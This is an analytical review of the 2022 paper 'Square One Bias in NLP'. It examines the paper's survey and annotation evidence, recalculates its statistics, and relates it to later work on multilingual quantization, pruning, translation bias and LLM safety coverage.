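# "Square One Bias in NLP": the 2022 paper by Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, its evidence and its reception

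## The claim that NLP has a standard experiment

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, search engines and chatbots. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) argued in *Square One Bias in NLP* that NLP research starts from one standard experiment and that most papers depart from it in only one respect. When the paper came out, Sebastian Ruder worked at Google, Ivan Vulić at the University of Cambridge and Anders Søgaard at the University of Copenhagen. They submitted a draft in November 2021 to ACL Rolling Review, the shared system for reviewing papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The final version appeared in May 2022 in Findings of ACL, a companion to the proceedings of the association's annual conference.

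An NLP experiment usually goes like this. A researcher picks a task, say deciding whether a film review is favourable, and takes a set of reviews that people have already labelled. The researcher trains a program on most of the reviews, runs it on the rest, and compares its answers with the labels. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 is a score for tasks where one kind of item matters more than the others, and it combines precision (how many of the items the program picked out were correct) with recall (how many of the correct items it picked out). The formula is the harmonic mean of the two:

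F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 of 100 reviews are unfavourable, and the program marks 8 as unfavourable, 6 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, its precision 0.75, its recall 0.6 and its F1 about 0.67. Accuracy and F1 can differ a good deal, but both measure only how often the program is right.

"Square one" is the paper's name for the standard experiment, in which researchers train a standard model on labelled English data and aim only for a high score on a performance measure such as accuracy. Ruder and his co-authors counted departures from it along four dimensions. To study multilinguality, researchers would train and test the film-review program on Finnish or Swahili as well as English. To study fairness and bias, they would check whether it makes more mistakes on reviews in one dialect than in another. For efficiency, they might shrink the program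 until it runs on a phone, and for interpretability, they might try to find out which words led to its output. The paper's term for the space of possible studies along these dimensions is the "research manifold". Square one bias is the claimed tendency to start from the standard experiment and move away from it along one dimension at a time.

### English as the default language

The complaint about English is older than the paper. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, recounted its history in a 2019 essay in The Gradient, an online magazine. At a workshop in 2009, she had objected to the then-common inference that a system with no built-in linguistic knowledge must be "language independent". She argued that researchers who keep improving a system on English test sets may be fitting it to English without knowing it. Unlike many other languages, English puts spaces between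 words, has few inflected forms and keeps a fairly fixed word order. In 2011 she advised researchers to name the language they study, even if it is English. The advice caught on only in 2019, when several colleagues independently named it after her, and it is now known as Bender's rule.

The rule is easy to follow, so it is a good test of what researchers take for granted. In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) checked how often papers follow it. They read 420 ACL papers from 1979 to 2020 and 550 papers from the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), then trained a classifier to label nearly 14,000. They found that 80 to 90% of LREC papers named their language, compared with a little over half of ACL papers. About a third of the hand-checked ACL papers should have named a language but did not. The share of ACL papers that named their language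 stayed mostly between 50 and 60% for four decades, with a rise in 2020. When an unnamed language could be identified from a dataset the paper cited, it was always English.

Before the joint paper, Ruder had argued for working on other languages in *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English* (2020), giving societal, linguistic, cultural, cognitive and machine-learning reasons. One example was the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it. Nobody writes English grammar into such a model, yet it does much worse on languages with elaborate word forms and free word order. He urged readers to follow Bender's rule, and advised anyone building a dataset to keep half the annotation budget for a second language. Vulić had helped to organise a 2019 workshop on linguistic typology, the study of how the world's languages vary, which picked up Bender's argument. The 2022 paper is broader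 than this earlier work because it treats English as one part of a wider default and covers fairness, efficiency and interpretability at the same time.

### The argument from early examples

"Square One Bias in NLP" bases its case for a standard experiment on the claim that people form a category from the examples they meet early, which then influence what they regard as typical. It argues that NLP researchers start with much the same examples, the experiments in their first course and first textbook, and so come to share a prototype of an NLP experiment. Research has to be new, so researchers can't build a career on repeating the prototype. But in this account, their colleagues judge a new paper by how it differs from the prototype, so the field rewards work that differs in one clear way.

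The psychology behind the opening step is less settled than the argument needs. Some experiments with adults do show the first examples weighing more than later ones. Elio and Anderson (1984), in *The effects of information order and learning mode on schema abstraction*, also found that order matters, but in their first experiment a narrow start seemed to help, which does not fit a complaint about narrow beginnings. In that experiment, 45 people learned to sort descriptions of imaginary people into two clubs, from details such as job, hobby and taste in music. One group started with the most common type of member and met the rarer types gradually, while another saw a representative mix from the start. By the end everyone had studied the same members. On the final test, the narrow-start group sorted 91% of the studied descriptions correctly, against 80% for the representative group. This gap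 fell just short of statistical significance, but the narrow-start group was also significantly surer of which members were typical. In two further experiments the result seemed to depend on how people learned, and those whom the researchers had led to analyse the material did better with representative samples.

An introductory course that opens with English sentiment data is a narrow start of this kind. Elio and Anderson's evidence suggests that this could be good teaching if the variety comes later, since their participants always went on to see the rest of the category. Whether NLP students do too depends on the whole curriculum and on what they read afterwards.

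Recent examples can also outweigh early ones. In *Infant categorization as a dynamic process linked to memory*, Althaus, Gliozzi and colleagues (2020) showed ten-month-old infants eight drawings of invented animals, in different orders. The infants then looked longer at an unusual animal than at an average one only if the last drawing in the series had been close to the average. A few minutes of infants looking at drawings is little direct evidence about scientists. But if something similar holds for adults at work, last year's conference would shape the prototype more than the first piece of coursework did. The prototype could still exist, but it would come from the current literature, and teaching would matter less.

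### Teachers, textbooks and prize papers

To find out how researchers are introduced to NLP, Ruder and colleagues surveyed people who teach it and received 71 responses. Over three quarters of the teachers used English data for the first experiment, and over three quarters used accuracy or F1 to score it. In about two thirds of the classes, most students shared a first language other than English, so the students' own language does not explain the choice of English.

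The teachers agreed much less about the task. Sentiment analysis, the sorting of texts by the attitude they express, was the opening task in 31.9% of courses. (That percentage fits 22 answers out of 69 and no whole number out of 71, so two respondents probably skipped the question.) Any prototype here is a loose one, with a usual language and a usual kind of score but no usual task. If the large shares for English data and for accuracy or F1 refer to the same set of answers, we can be sure only that more than half of the courses combined the two, though the true overlap may well be higher.

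Textbooks support the claim less strongly. The authors looked up the first experiment in each of five textbooks published between 1999 and 2019. All five experiments use English, though the first book on the list pairs it with French. The objective varies from book to book, so accuracy does not appear as the only goal.

They also examined the eight papers that won ACL's Test-of-Time awards in 2021 and 2022. These awards go to older papers with lasting influence, so they are a fair guide to the work the field considers exemplary. Seven of the eight evaluated only on English and six aimed only at accuracy or F1, so at least five did both.

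Eight papers is a very small sample, and the figure should be compared with ordinary papers from the same years. Bender's essay in The Gradient gives some rough counts. By one of them, English figured in 87% of papers at ACL 2004 and 2008, 86% in 2012 and 90% in 2016. The shares for English and Chinese add up to more than 100% in several years, so some of the English papers also covered other languages, and the counts don't exactly match "only English". Even so, seven in eight is about what one would expect from eight papers drawn at random, so the prize papers give no sign that the field favours English work when giving awards.

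The awards also fit poorly with the last step of the argument. If the field rewards papers for leaving square one in a single respect, its most honoured papers should show such departures, but at least five of the eight did not depart from it in either language or objective. A defender could answer that these papers are old and helped to define the standard from which later authors departed. That is plausible, but it makes the awards evidence about where the prototype came from. The claim about rewards needs evidence on how reviewers and readers treat papers that change one thing compared with papers that change several, which neither the questionnaire nor the textbooks provide.

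English has remained the most studied language since. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, used a language model to sort 7,906 papers, mostly from conferences between 2023 and 2025, by the languages they studied. The model classed 6,152 of them (78%) as studying only English and 350 as studying only one other language. It sensibly counted a paper as English when the abstract named no language but mentioned a well-known English benchmark. On a hand-labelled sample of 100 papers, the model's labels matched exactly 93% of the time, and most of its errors were on papers that assumed English without naming it or on multilingual papers with unclear coverage. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but English is clearly dominant.

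### From teaching to research habits

The questionnaire shows that many students start in the same place, but it cannot establish that this affects their later research because it doesn't compare groups who were taught differently. A test of the causal claim could follow students whose first assignment used, say, Turkish data and measured fairness as well as accuracy, to see whether their later papers ranged more widely than those of students who had the usual introduction. An easier study could ask established researchers about their own first experiments and compare the answers with their later publications.

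Without such a comparison, other explanations are just as plausible. Research may influence teaching instead, since people who teach NLP have often done research in it and choose first exercises that resemble the work they know. Or teaching and research may share a cause, such as the availability of data. In August 2019, according to The Gradient, a public catalogue of language resources listed 961 for English and another 121 for American English. German came next with 216, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages had far fewer. A lecturer looking for a clean labelled dataset and a doctoral student looking for a benchmark would both end up with English, whatever examples either had seen before. Bender also writes that reviewers often mistake the best result on English for the best result on the task and cannot judge the value of a result on another language. Such reviewers make English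 the safe choice even for authors who would prefer to work on another language.

The explanations matter because they call for different solutions. A more varied first assignment should help if the cause is habits formed in the classroom. It would do less good if the cause is a shortage of data, because students would leave with broader interests but without the data to pursue them.

Ruder and colleagues seem to have come to rely less on the teaching story. An abstract they posted on Google's research site, marked as "to appear", begins with the first experiment the reader is likely to have done, and bases the existence of square one on "surveys". The published abstract refers instead to "the prototypical NLP experiment" and replaces the surveys with a manual classification of recent papers, 461 of them from ACL 2021. The classification is a safer basis for the claim, because a standard experiment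 can exist whether or not anybody learned it in class, and counting what researchers publish is the way to find out if it does.

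## How the papers were counted and what the counts show

Ruder and colleagues hand-labelled the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, out of 779 accepted. They recorded whether each paper evaluated only on English, whether it scored its system only by accuracy or F1, and which of the four dimensions it contributed to. They wanted dimensions that apply to any task and that at least 5% of the papers address. Privacy and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or altered input) are not among the four, so a paper that makes a system both faster and more private counts as departing from square one in only one respect.

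### The rules for each dimension

A paper counted towards a dimension only if it made a practical contribution to it and reported measurable results, so a position paper calling for fairer systems would presumably not qualify. Efficiency covered any analysis of memory, speed or computational complexity (how fast the work grows with input size). Fairness and bias covered papers that made a system fairer in a particular setting or analysed a method's bias, for instance on gender. Interpretability papers had to explain a model's predictions, which they could do through a user study, an analysis of correlations or a qualitative look at features that people can understand.

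A paper counted as multilingual if it evaluated on at least three languages, or four if it was about machine translation, because even a standard translation experiment involves two. A study of Korean alone therefore did not count as departing from square one, even though square one is defined as using English. Neither did a paper comparing English with Chinese. English-only papers made up 69.4% of the total and multilingual papers 13.9%, which leaves a fairly large remainder of 16.7%, or 77 papers. Most of these probably dealt with one language other than English or with translation between a single pair.

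The rule is defensible, because a method that works on Korean may be as closely fitted to Korean as other methods are to English. But it favours breadth over depth, since it gives credit for multilinguality to someone who runs an existing program on three languages but not to someone who spends years on the grammar of one neglected language.

### The overall figures

The paper gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of papers follow.

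| Label | Share of 461 papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 69.4% | 320 |
| Accuracy or F1 only | 38.8% | 179 |
| Multilinguality | 13.9% | 64 |
| Fairness and bias | 6.3% | 29 |
| Efficiency | 17.8% | 82 |
| Interpretability | 11.7% | 54 |
| None of the four dimensions | 56.6% | 261 |
| Two or more dimensions | 6.1% | 28 |

English is the default in these figures, but only 38.8% of the papers used accuracy or F1 alone. One reason is that these metrics don't suit every task. None of the 12 papers on summarisation or the 18 on language generation used only accuracy or F1, because researchers usually score generated text by its overlap with a text that a person wrote. A summarisation paper concerned only with its overlap score is at square one in spirit, but the 38.8% leaves it out. The share of papers concerned only with performance must therefore be higher, though we can't tell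 from the labels by how much.

More than half of the papers contributed to none of the four dimensions, so the typical ACL paper did not leave square one in any of the ways that Ruder and colleagues counted. Of the 200 papers that contributed to at least one dimension, 172 (86%) contributed to only one. The claim that most papers depart from square one along one dimension is therefore true only of those 200.

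The paper's text gives 26 as the number of papers with two or more dimensions, but 6.1% of 461 is 28. The larger number fits the other figures better. The four dimensions have 229 labels in total across 200 papers, which is 29 more labels than papers. Having 27 papers with two labels and one with three would produce exactly that difference.

### How many papers are fully at square one

Ruder and colleagues do not give the share of papers that meet every part of the square one definition, and they did not label whether a paper used a standard model. Their figures do allow a partial estimate. Of the 261 papers that contributed to none of the four dimensions, at most 77 used a language other than English, so between 184 and 261 papers, or 40 to 57% of all the papers, met both conditions. Also requiring that a paper used only accuracy or F1 lowers the maximum to 39% and leaves no useful minimum.

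All 18 papers on sentiment analysis used only English, 13 used only accuracy or F1, and 14 contributed to none of the four dimensions. At least nine must therefore have had all three features. Sentiment analysis was also the most common first exercise in the survey of teachers, so many students start with an area where research is close to what the paper describes as a standard experiment. This is consistent with the explanation based on teaching, but a shortage of data in other languages would explain it just as well.

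Only four of the ten papers on syntax, the study of sentence structure, were limited to English, while three were multilingual and two addressed more than one dimension. In computational social science, which uses text to study society, four of 18 papers dealt with fairness, a much higher share than in the conference as a whole, but none was multilingual and none addressed more than one dimension. Half of the eight papers in the best-paper session used only English, compared with 69.4% overall. Eight papers is a small sample, but there is no sign in it, or in the older prize papers, that the field favours English-only work when it gives awards.

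The area figures contain an error in the row for information retrieval (the technology behind search engines). The row lists one of the 12 papers under two or more dimensions, but none under any of the four dimensions. Whichever entry is wrong, the overall percentages hardly change, because one paper is only 0.2% of the total.

### Comparing the combinations with chance

The figure of 6.1% sounds like strong evidence that researchers avoid combining dimensions. But each dimension is uncommon by itself, and combinations of uncommon things are rare even when nobody avoids them. The calculation below is not in the paper, though it needs only the paper's percentages. Suppose the four dimensions were independent, so that knowing a paper studies efficiency tells us nothing about whether it is also multilingual. The expected share of papers with no dimension would then be the product of the four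 shares that lack each one:

(1 − 0.139) × (1 − 0.063) × (1 − 0.178) × (1 − 0.117) ≈ 0.586

To get the share with exactly one dimension, we multiply each dimension's share by the chance of lacking the other three and add up the four results, which gives about 0.338. The rest have two or more:

1 − 0.586 − 0.338 ≈ 0.076

The expected share is 7.6%, or about 35 papers, and Ruder and colleagues found 28. Chance could easily explain the shortfall, since random variation alone would move the count by about six papers in either direction. The headline figure mostly reflects how rare each dimension is.

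| Group of papers | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| No dimension | 270 | 261 |
| Exactly one dimension | 156 | 172 |
| Two or more dimensions | 35 | 28 |
| Multilinguality with efficiency | 11 | 17 |
| At least two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability | 14 | 4 or 5 |

If combinations are uncommon just because each dimension is rare, more work on each would produce more combinations without any special effort. Under independence, doubling all four shares would raise the share of papers with two or more dimensions from 7.6% to about 26%. If researchers were instead reluctant to combine dimensions, we would want to persuade those who already study fairness to add a second language.

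The total combines two opposite patterns. Papers combined multilinguality and efficiency more often than expected by chance. Translation is a likely reason, since it is often multilingual and its researchers have long cared about speed. Combinations among multilinguality, fairness and interpretability were about a third as common as expected if the topics were independent, and so few would rarely occur by chance. Papers combining efficiency with fairness or interpretability also seem to have been scarce. The totals imply fewer than ten, compared with about 14 expected under independence.

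"Square One Bias in NLP" has a stronger argument than its headline figure. According to its abstract, most work on fairness or interpretability considers only English. About 80 of the papers counted dealt with one or the other, and at most five of those were multilingual, a much lower rate than for the conference as a whole. Some of the rest may have used Chinese, or English and one other language, so "only English" goes slightly beyond what was counted. Still, papers in this sample rarely combined fairness or interpretability with multilingual work, which matters if findings about fairness in English do not hold in other languages.

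Ruder and colleagues also checked two small sets of specialist papers, where they expected to find work outside square one. One set was ten papers from BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks. The other was the 20 talks on efficient models at EMNLP 2021, another leading NLP conference. Of these 20 papers, 17 used only English, one used Indonesian, one used Chinese, and one was about translation among several languages. The translation paper was the only one of the 20 to combine two of the four dimensions.

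Two more of the EMNLP papers combined efficiency with privacy or with robustness. Counting them would raise the multi-dimensional share from one in 20 to three in 20, so the choice of dimensions strongly affects the result. The check also casts some doubt on whether efficiency and multilinguality generally go together. About a fifth of the efficiency papers at ACL were multilingual, but only one of the 20 at EMNLP was. With 20 papers the difference could be chance, or the ACL combinations may have come mainly from translation researchers, few of whom sent their work to a track on efficient models.

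### How far to trust the labels

Ruder and colleagues do not report how often two people labelling the same paper agreed. Annotators can disagree even about which languages a paper studies. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) had two people independently list the languages studied in 431 papers from the ACL's online archive, and the two lists matched exactly for 73.2% of the papers. Agreement was lower on English than on most other languages, perhaps because so many papers that study English don't name it.

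An exact match is a stricter test than the square one labels require, since two people could disagree about whether a paper studies seven languages or eight and still both call it multilingual. Deciding whether a paper makes a "practical contribution" to efficiency or interpretability takes more judgement, so the lack of an agreement figure is a bigger problem there. The large shares, such as 69.4% for English only, would still be large if a fair number of labels were wrong. But only four or five papers combine multilinguality, fairness and interpretability, and a handful of disputed labels could double that number. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard released their annotations, so other researchers can check them.

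The sample also covers only one conference in one year, and it leaves out the 318 accepted papers that had no talk. Gagnier and Kirubakaran's random sample of the archive, which spans venues and years, suggests that the share of papers on English depends on the venue. English was among the languages studied in 204 of their 431 papers (47%), while more than two thirds of the papers at ACL 2021 studied only English. Some of this difference may come from how annotators treat papers that name no language, but a flagship conference could plausibly focus more on English than the workshops and regional meetings that the archive also covers.

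### Later counts of languages

Later counts cover language. The most useful one looks at research on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because this field barely existed at ACL conferences in 2021 and could have started with different habits. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from ACL-family conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They read the papers and dropped 28% as off-topic. Unlike Ruder and colleagues, they measured agreement between annotators, using sets of 20 papers, and found that the annotators' lists of languages overlapped by 96% on average.

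| Year | English only | All others | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, and the English-only lead did grow in number of papers, from five in 2020 to 83 in 2024. They also write that the growth is disproportionately in English-only research, but their own counts do not support this. Between 2023 and 2024, English-only papers increased 4.5 times and the others 4.4 times, so the English-only share stayed about the same.

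Over the five years, that share was 78%, the same as Barkhordar and colleagues found for NLP papers in general. Safety research seems to have adopted the field's usual habit without making it noticeably worse. Both figures are higher than the 69.4% at ACL 2021, but this is weak evidence of a rise because the studies chose papers differently and used different rules for papers that name no language.

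Papers also continued to leave English unnamed. In the sample from Yong and colleagues, 50.6% of the English-only papers never mentioned the language, whereas every paper on another language, or on several, named the languages it studied. Languages other than English mostly appeared in large multilingual evaluations, and few papers studied one of them in depth. Afrikaans, for example, appeared only once, in a paper that covered about 30 languages. The three-language rule used for ACL 2021 would count that paper as a departure from square one, but not the detailed studies of Bulgarian and Nepali social media that Yong and colleagues single out for praise.

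*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 and found a clear increase in such work from late 2023. The datasets in these studies cover 111 languages. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while languages such as Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. About 90% of the datasets include at least one of the languages with the richest digital resources, and fewer than 8% include any from the group with almost none. Because the review selected work beyond English, it doesn't show whether such work has gained on English. For comparison with English, it cites an earlier survey of safety datasets, in which 78.5% were exclusively in English.

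In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and concluded that safety tests, too, are still largely designed for settings where English dominates.

Fairness across languages was one of the combinations that few ACL 2021 papers studied, but there is now enough research on it for a survey. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), Gamboa and Feng reviewed studies that measure or reduce social bias outside English. They found that researchers favored certain languages and had run few experiments on reducing bias in several languages.

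## Why changing one thing at a time can mislead

Few papers combine the four dimensions, and Ruder and colleagues argue that researchers often can't work out a combined result from separate studies. They say the dimensions interact, so changing two together can have a different effect from the sum of the two separate changes.

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 90 points at square one, 89 after compression, and 80 in another language. If the two losses added up, the compressed system would score 79 in the other language, but suppose it scores 70. A researcher who only compressed the English system and another who only changed the language would both have reported correct results, but neither could have known about the extra 9-point loss.

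For two factors, the usual formula is

y = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b12·x1·x2

where y is the score, x1 is 1 for a compressed system and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 for the other language and 0 for English. In the example b0 is 90, b1 is −1, b2 is −10 and b12, the interaction, is −9. The last term is zero unless x1 and x2 are both 1, so a study that changes only one of them carries no information about b12. Four yes-or-no dimensions give 16 combinations, of which square one and the four single departures make up only five.

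*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) provides real numbers for the same calculation. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision. Soualhi quantized small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families to 4 bits per weight and tested them on ten-option multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In the table, the interaction is the change in a language minus the change in English for the same model.

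| Model | Language | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | English | 65.5 | 61.2 | −4.3 | |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Arabic | 48.6 | 37.2 | −11.4 | −7.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Hindi | 56.8 | 52.9 | −3.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | English | 57.3 | 52.4 | −4.9 | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Arabic | 36.9 | 36.2 | −0.7 | +4.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | English | 66.0 | 66.2 | +0.2 | |
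| Qwen 3.5 4B | Arabic | 55.4 | 52.7 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

For the larger Gemma model (E4B), adding the separate effects predicts an Arabic score of 44.3, which is about 7 points too high. The same calculation for Hindi is accurate to within half a point. In the smaller Gemma model, the Arabic score fell less than the English score. Each interaction is calculated from four scores and carries the sampling error of all four, so the smaller interactions here could be due to chance.

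The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in points or percentages. A fall from 60 to 54 and a fall from 30 to 27 differ in points, but both are losses of 10%. The larger Gemma model loses more in Arabic than in English on either scale, with its score falling by 23% in Arabic and 7% in English.

### Results that fail outside English

Most of the examples in *Square One Bias in NLP* show the simpler problem that what works on English often works less well on other languages. Ruder and his co-authors sort them by where the habit of defaulting to English comes in.

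Some of the examples concern architecture. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard mention the n-gram model, which Ruder had already discussed in 2020, and the LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM predicts grammatical agreement less accurately in Basque, which has elaborate word forms and fairly free word order, than in English. Tokenizers, which split words into pieces for a model, work poorly for languages that form words by repeating parts of them.

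Others concern annotation. Researchers often make test sets for new languages by translating English ones, and the translations keep traces of English word order and vocabulary. Models that learned from English therefore look better on them than they would on text originally written in the language. The choice of data also introduces bias, which the paper calls "selection bias". For many years the field relied on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, and so learned more about news than about other writing. The last group concerns protocol. To test whether a model can transfer a skill to a new language, researchers usually train it on English first, although other source languages generally work better.

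The Basque result compares one kind of model in two languages, so it estimates b2 in the formula, and a researcher who adds Basque and changes nothing else will find it. Some of the other examples do contain an interaction. LSTMs lose more performance than newer attention-based models when transferred to distant languages, so the better model can depend on the language. But architecture is not one of the four dimensions, and an ordinary multilingual paper that compares two models would reveal this interaction.

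These examples are a good argument for working on more languages, as Bender had urged since 2009, but they give little support to the further claim that researchers should combine languages with fairness, efficiency or interpretability. This part of the paper mostly offers possibilities to support that claim. For instance, Ruder and colleagues call it "not inconceivable" that one method might be fairer than another when the source language is English but not when it is German. They later cite these examples as the clearest illustration of their argument, but their short list of exceptions, the papers that did combine dimensions, provides better evidence.

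### Faster translation and gender

*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether making translation programs faster makes them worse at translating gender correctly. Each English test sentence reveals the person's gender, as in "That physician is a funny lady!", so a program translating it into Spanish or German doesn't have to guess. Some sentences fit a stereotype (a father who is a mechanic) and others go against one (a sister who is a physician).

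They trained and ran models with every combination of seven layer layouts, two attention mechanisms, two levels of numerical precision and two search settings, which gave 56 versions for each language pair. They averaged each result over three training runs. Combining the speed-ups cut translation time by about 80%. For German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 27.2 to 24.7.

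| Correctly gendered job titles | Before speed-ups | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, stereotypical | 67.7% | 61.0% | −6.7 |
| German, anti-stereotypical | 39.7% | 23.3% | −16.4 |
| Spanish, stereotypical | 80.9% | 73.1% | −7.8 |
| Spanish, anti-stereotypical | 44.2% | 34.9% | −9.3 |

The interaction between speed and type of sentence is −9.7 points in German but only −1.5 in Spanish. The German and Spanish models also learned from different data, so the gap may not be due to language alone. Ruder and colleagues identify the study behind these figures as the only ACL 2021 paper to cover three dimensions. It involves only English, Spanish and German, one language fewer than their threshold for translation papers.

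The same results show that changes do not always interact much. In German, the four speed-ups in the fastest system, applied one at a time, lowered accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences by amounts that add up to 17.5 points. Applied together, they lowered it by 16.4 points, so separate studies would have predicted the joint effect well. In Spanish, the separate losses add up to 14.0 points but the joint loss was 9.3, so adding the separate losses would have overestimated the joint effect.

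The study also suggests that counting 16 combinations exaggerates the work involved. Researchers have to change a system to compress it, but they usually only measure its fairness. Renduchintala and colleagues found the interaction by running another test on models they had already built for speed. Anyone who works on efficiency could do the same with an extra test set.

### Pruning with little data

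Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, studied pruning, which removes the weights that seem to matter least. They trained models, mostly on text from religious magazines, to translate from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, then tested them on other material such as software documentation. When every language had 200,000 training sentences, models with 90% of their weights removed did better on this unfamiliar text than full models. The advantage disappeared when German had all 1.9 million of its training sentences.

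Ahia and colleagues attribute this to the full model memorising oddities of the magazines that were no use elsewhere. On the least typical sentences in the German training data, the full model scored 62 BLEU and the pruned model 25. On new sentences of the same kind, the full model scored 22.4 and the pruned model 23.1.

Cutting the German data to roughly the size of the Hausa data separated the effect of language from the effect of data size. German then behaved like the three African languages, so pruning interacts with data size, and this affects languages such as Hausa because they have less data. Only German provides the comparison with plentiful data. Human raters also saw little difference between full and pruned models on the magazine text, with average ratings never more than 0.14 apart on a six-point scale.

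Ruder and colleagues also cite Hansen and Søgaard (2021), who found that pruning affects accuracy unequally across demographic groups and that the gaps tend to be smaller in larger models. Together with the work on translation speed, this provides some evidence that efficiency interacts with other things researchers care about, but much less evidence about interpretability.

### Quantization across languages

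Ruder later took part in a much larger test of one combination. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, a paper on which he is the last author, quantized four models of 8 to 103 billion weights and tested them in up to 23 languages. The simplest method stores each weight w as a whole number:

stored value = round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

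N is the number of bits. With 4 bits, Δ is the largest weight divided by 7, so every weight becomes a whole number between −7 and 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3, which is later converted back to 0.3. Better methods calculate a separate Δ for each small group of weights, which reduces rounding errors.

With a 4-bit method of this better kind, the 35-billion-weight Command R model lost 2.2% of its score on English mathematics problems and an average of 13.1% in five other languages. This large interaction between compression and language did not hold for the 103-billion-weight model in the same family, which lost 4.4% in English and 3.0% in the other languages. Across all the automatic tests, scores usually fell more in languages that don't use the Latin script, which fits the idea that English results understate the damage from compression.

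The human evaluation does not show the same pattern. People compared answers from the 103-billion-weight model before and after 4-bit quantization, on 150 difficult prompts in each language. The quantized model scored −16.6% for French, −16.0% for Japanese, −7.4% for English and −4.6% for both Spanish and Korean. A score of −16% means the quantized model won 42% of the comparisons, rather than the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. With only 150 prompts, chance could move a score by about eight points, so the ranking of the languages is uncertain. On easier prompts, English did worse than the other four languages.

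Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage, because Japanese performance fell 1.7% on those tests but 16.0% in the human evaluation. They may well be right that the tests underestimate it, but the 1.7% is a drop in test score and the 16.0% is a shift in win rate, so the ratio between them means little.

More recently, Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed very small models (fewer than 4 billion weights) to 3 bits per weight. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

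Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) report an apparent counterexample in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They compressed Llama 3.3 70B by a method that uses a sample text to decide which weights to store more precisely. They tried samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, tested the results in English and Norwegian, and found no significant differences between the samples. So an English sample did not seem to put Norwegian at a disadvantage. But because their significance tests only compare the samples with one another, they do not show whether compression harms performance in Norwegian more than in English.

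Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, also varied the sample text, using two smaller models and ten languages. Samples in other languages, or in a mixture of languages, mostly improved perplexity, but the benefit for practical tasks was less clear. On a multilingual knowledge test, one model scored 50.5% with a mixed sample and 48.9% with an English one, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The two studies are therefore compatible. The language of the sample may matter somewhat, but its effect on tasks seems small.

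### Quantization and social bias

Compression can increase one kind of harm and reduce another, so a few careful studies can't establish a single effect on bias for other researchers to allow for. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxic language.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 sets of questions. On one set, 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the overall bias score did not change significantly. Most switches were on questions where the model had been nearly undecided. Bias rose by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and fell by as much as 14.1% for others. These are the extremes of many comparisons, so chance probably accounts for part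 of their size. Still, a single average would have hidden the changes, much as an English-only test hides a drop in performance in Arabic.

The effects also vary with details that few researchers would think of as a dimension. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested ten models, each with five kinds of quantization, and asked them the same questions using five different prompts. The rate of biased answers moved in the same direction for all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 combinations of model and quantization. In one family of models, every kind of quantization reduced biased answers at the smallest size and increased them at the next size up.

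Some of the apparent reductions in bias were misleading because the models also became more evasive. One quantized model gave biased answers 15.1 percentage points less often, but it also answered "unknown" 16 points more often when the text contained the answer. This kind of evasion increased in 20 of the 26 cases with fewer biased answers.

This evidence supports Ruder and colleagues' warning about relying on one setting, but it also makes their remedy harder to apply. A paper that studies compression and fairness together covers two dimensions, but if it uses only one model and one prompt, its result may still reverse on another model.

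### Privacy and the middle of the range

In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) followed up on the criticism that researchers treat such goals as independent. They examined three goals: privacy, equal performance across languages, and the ability to trace a model's output to particular training examples.

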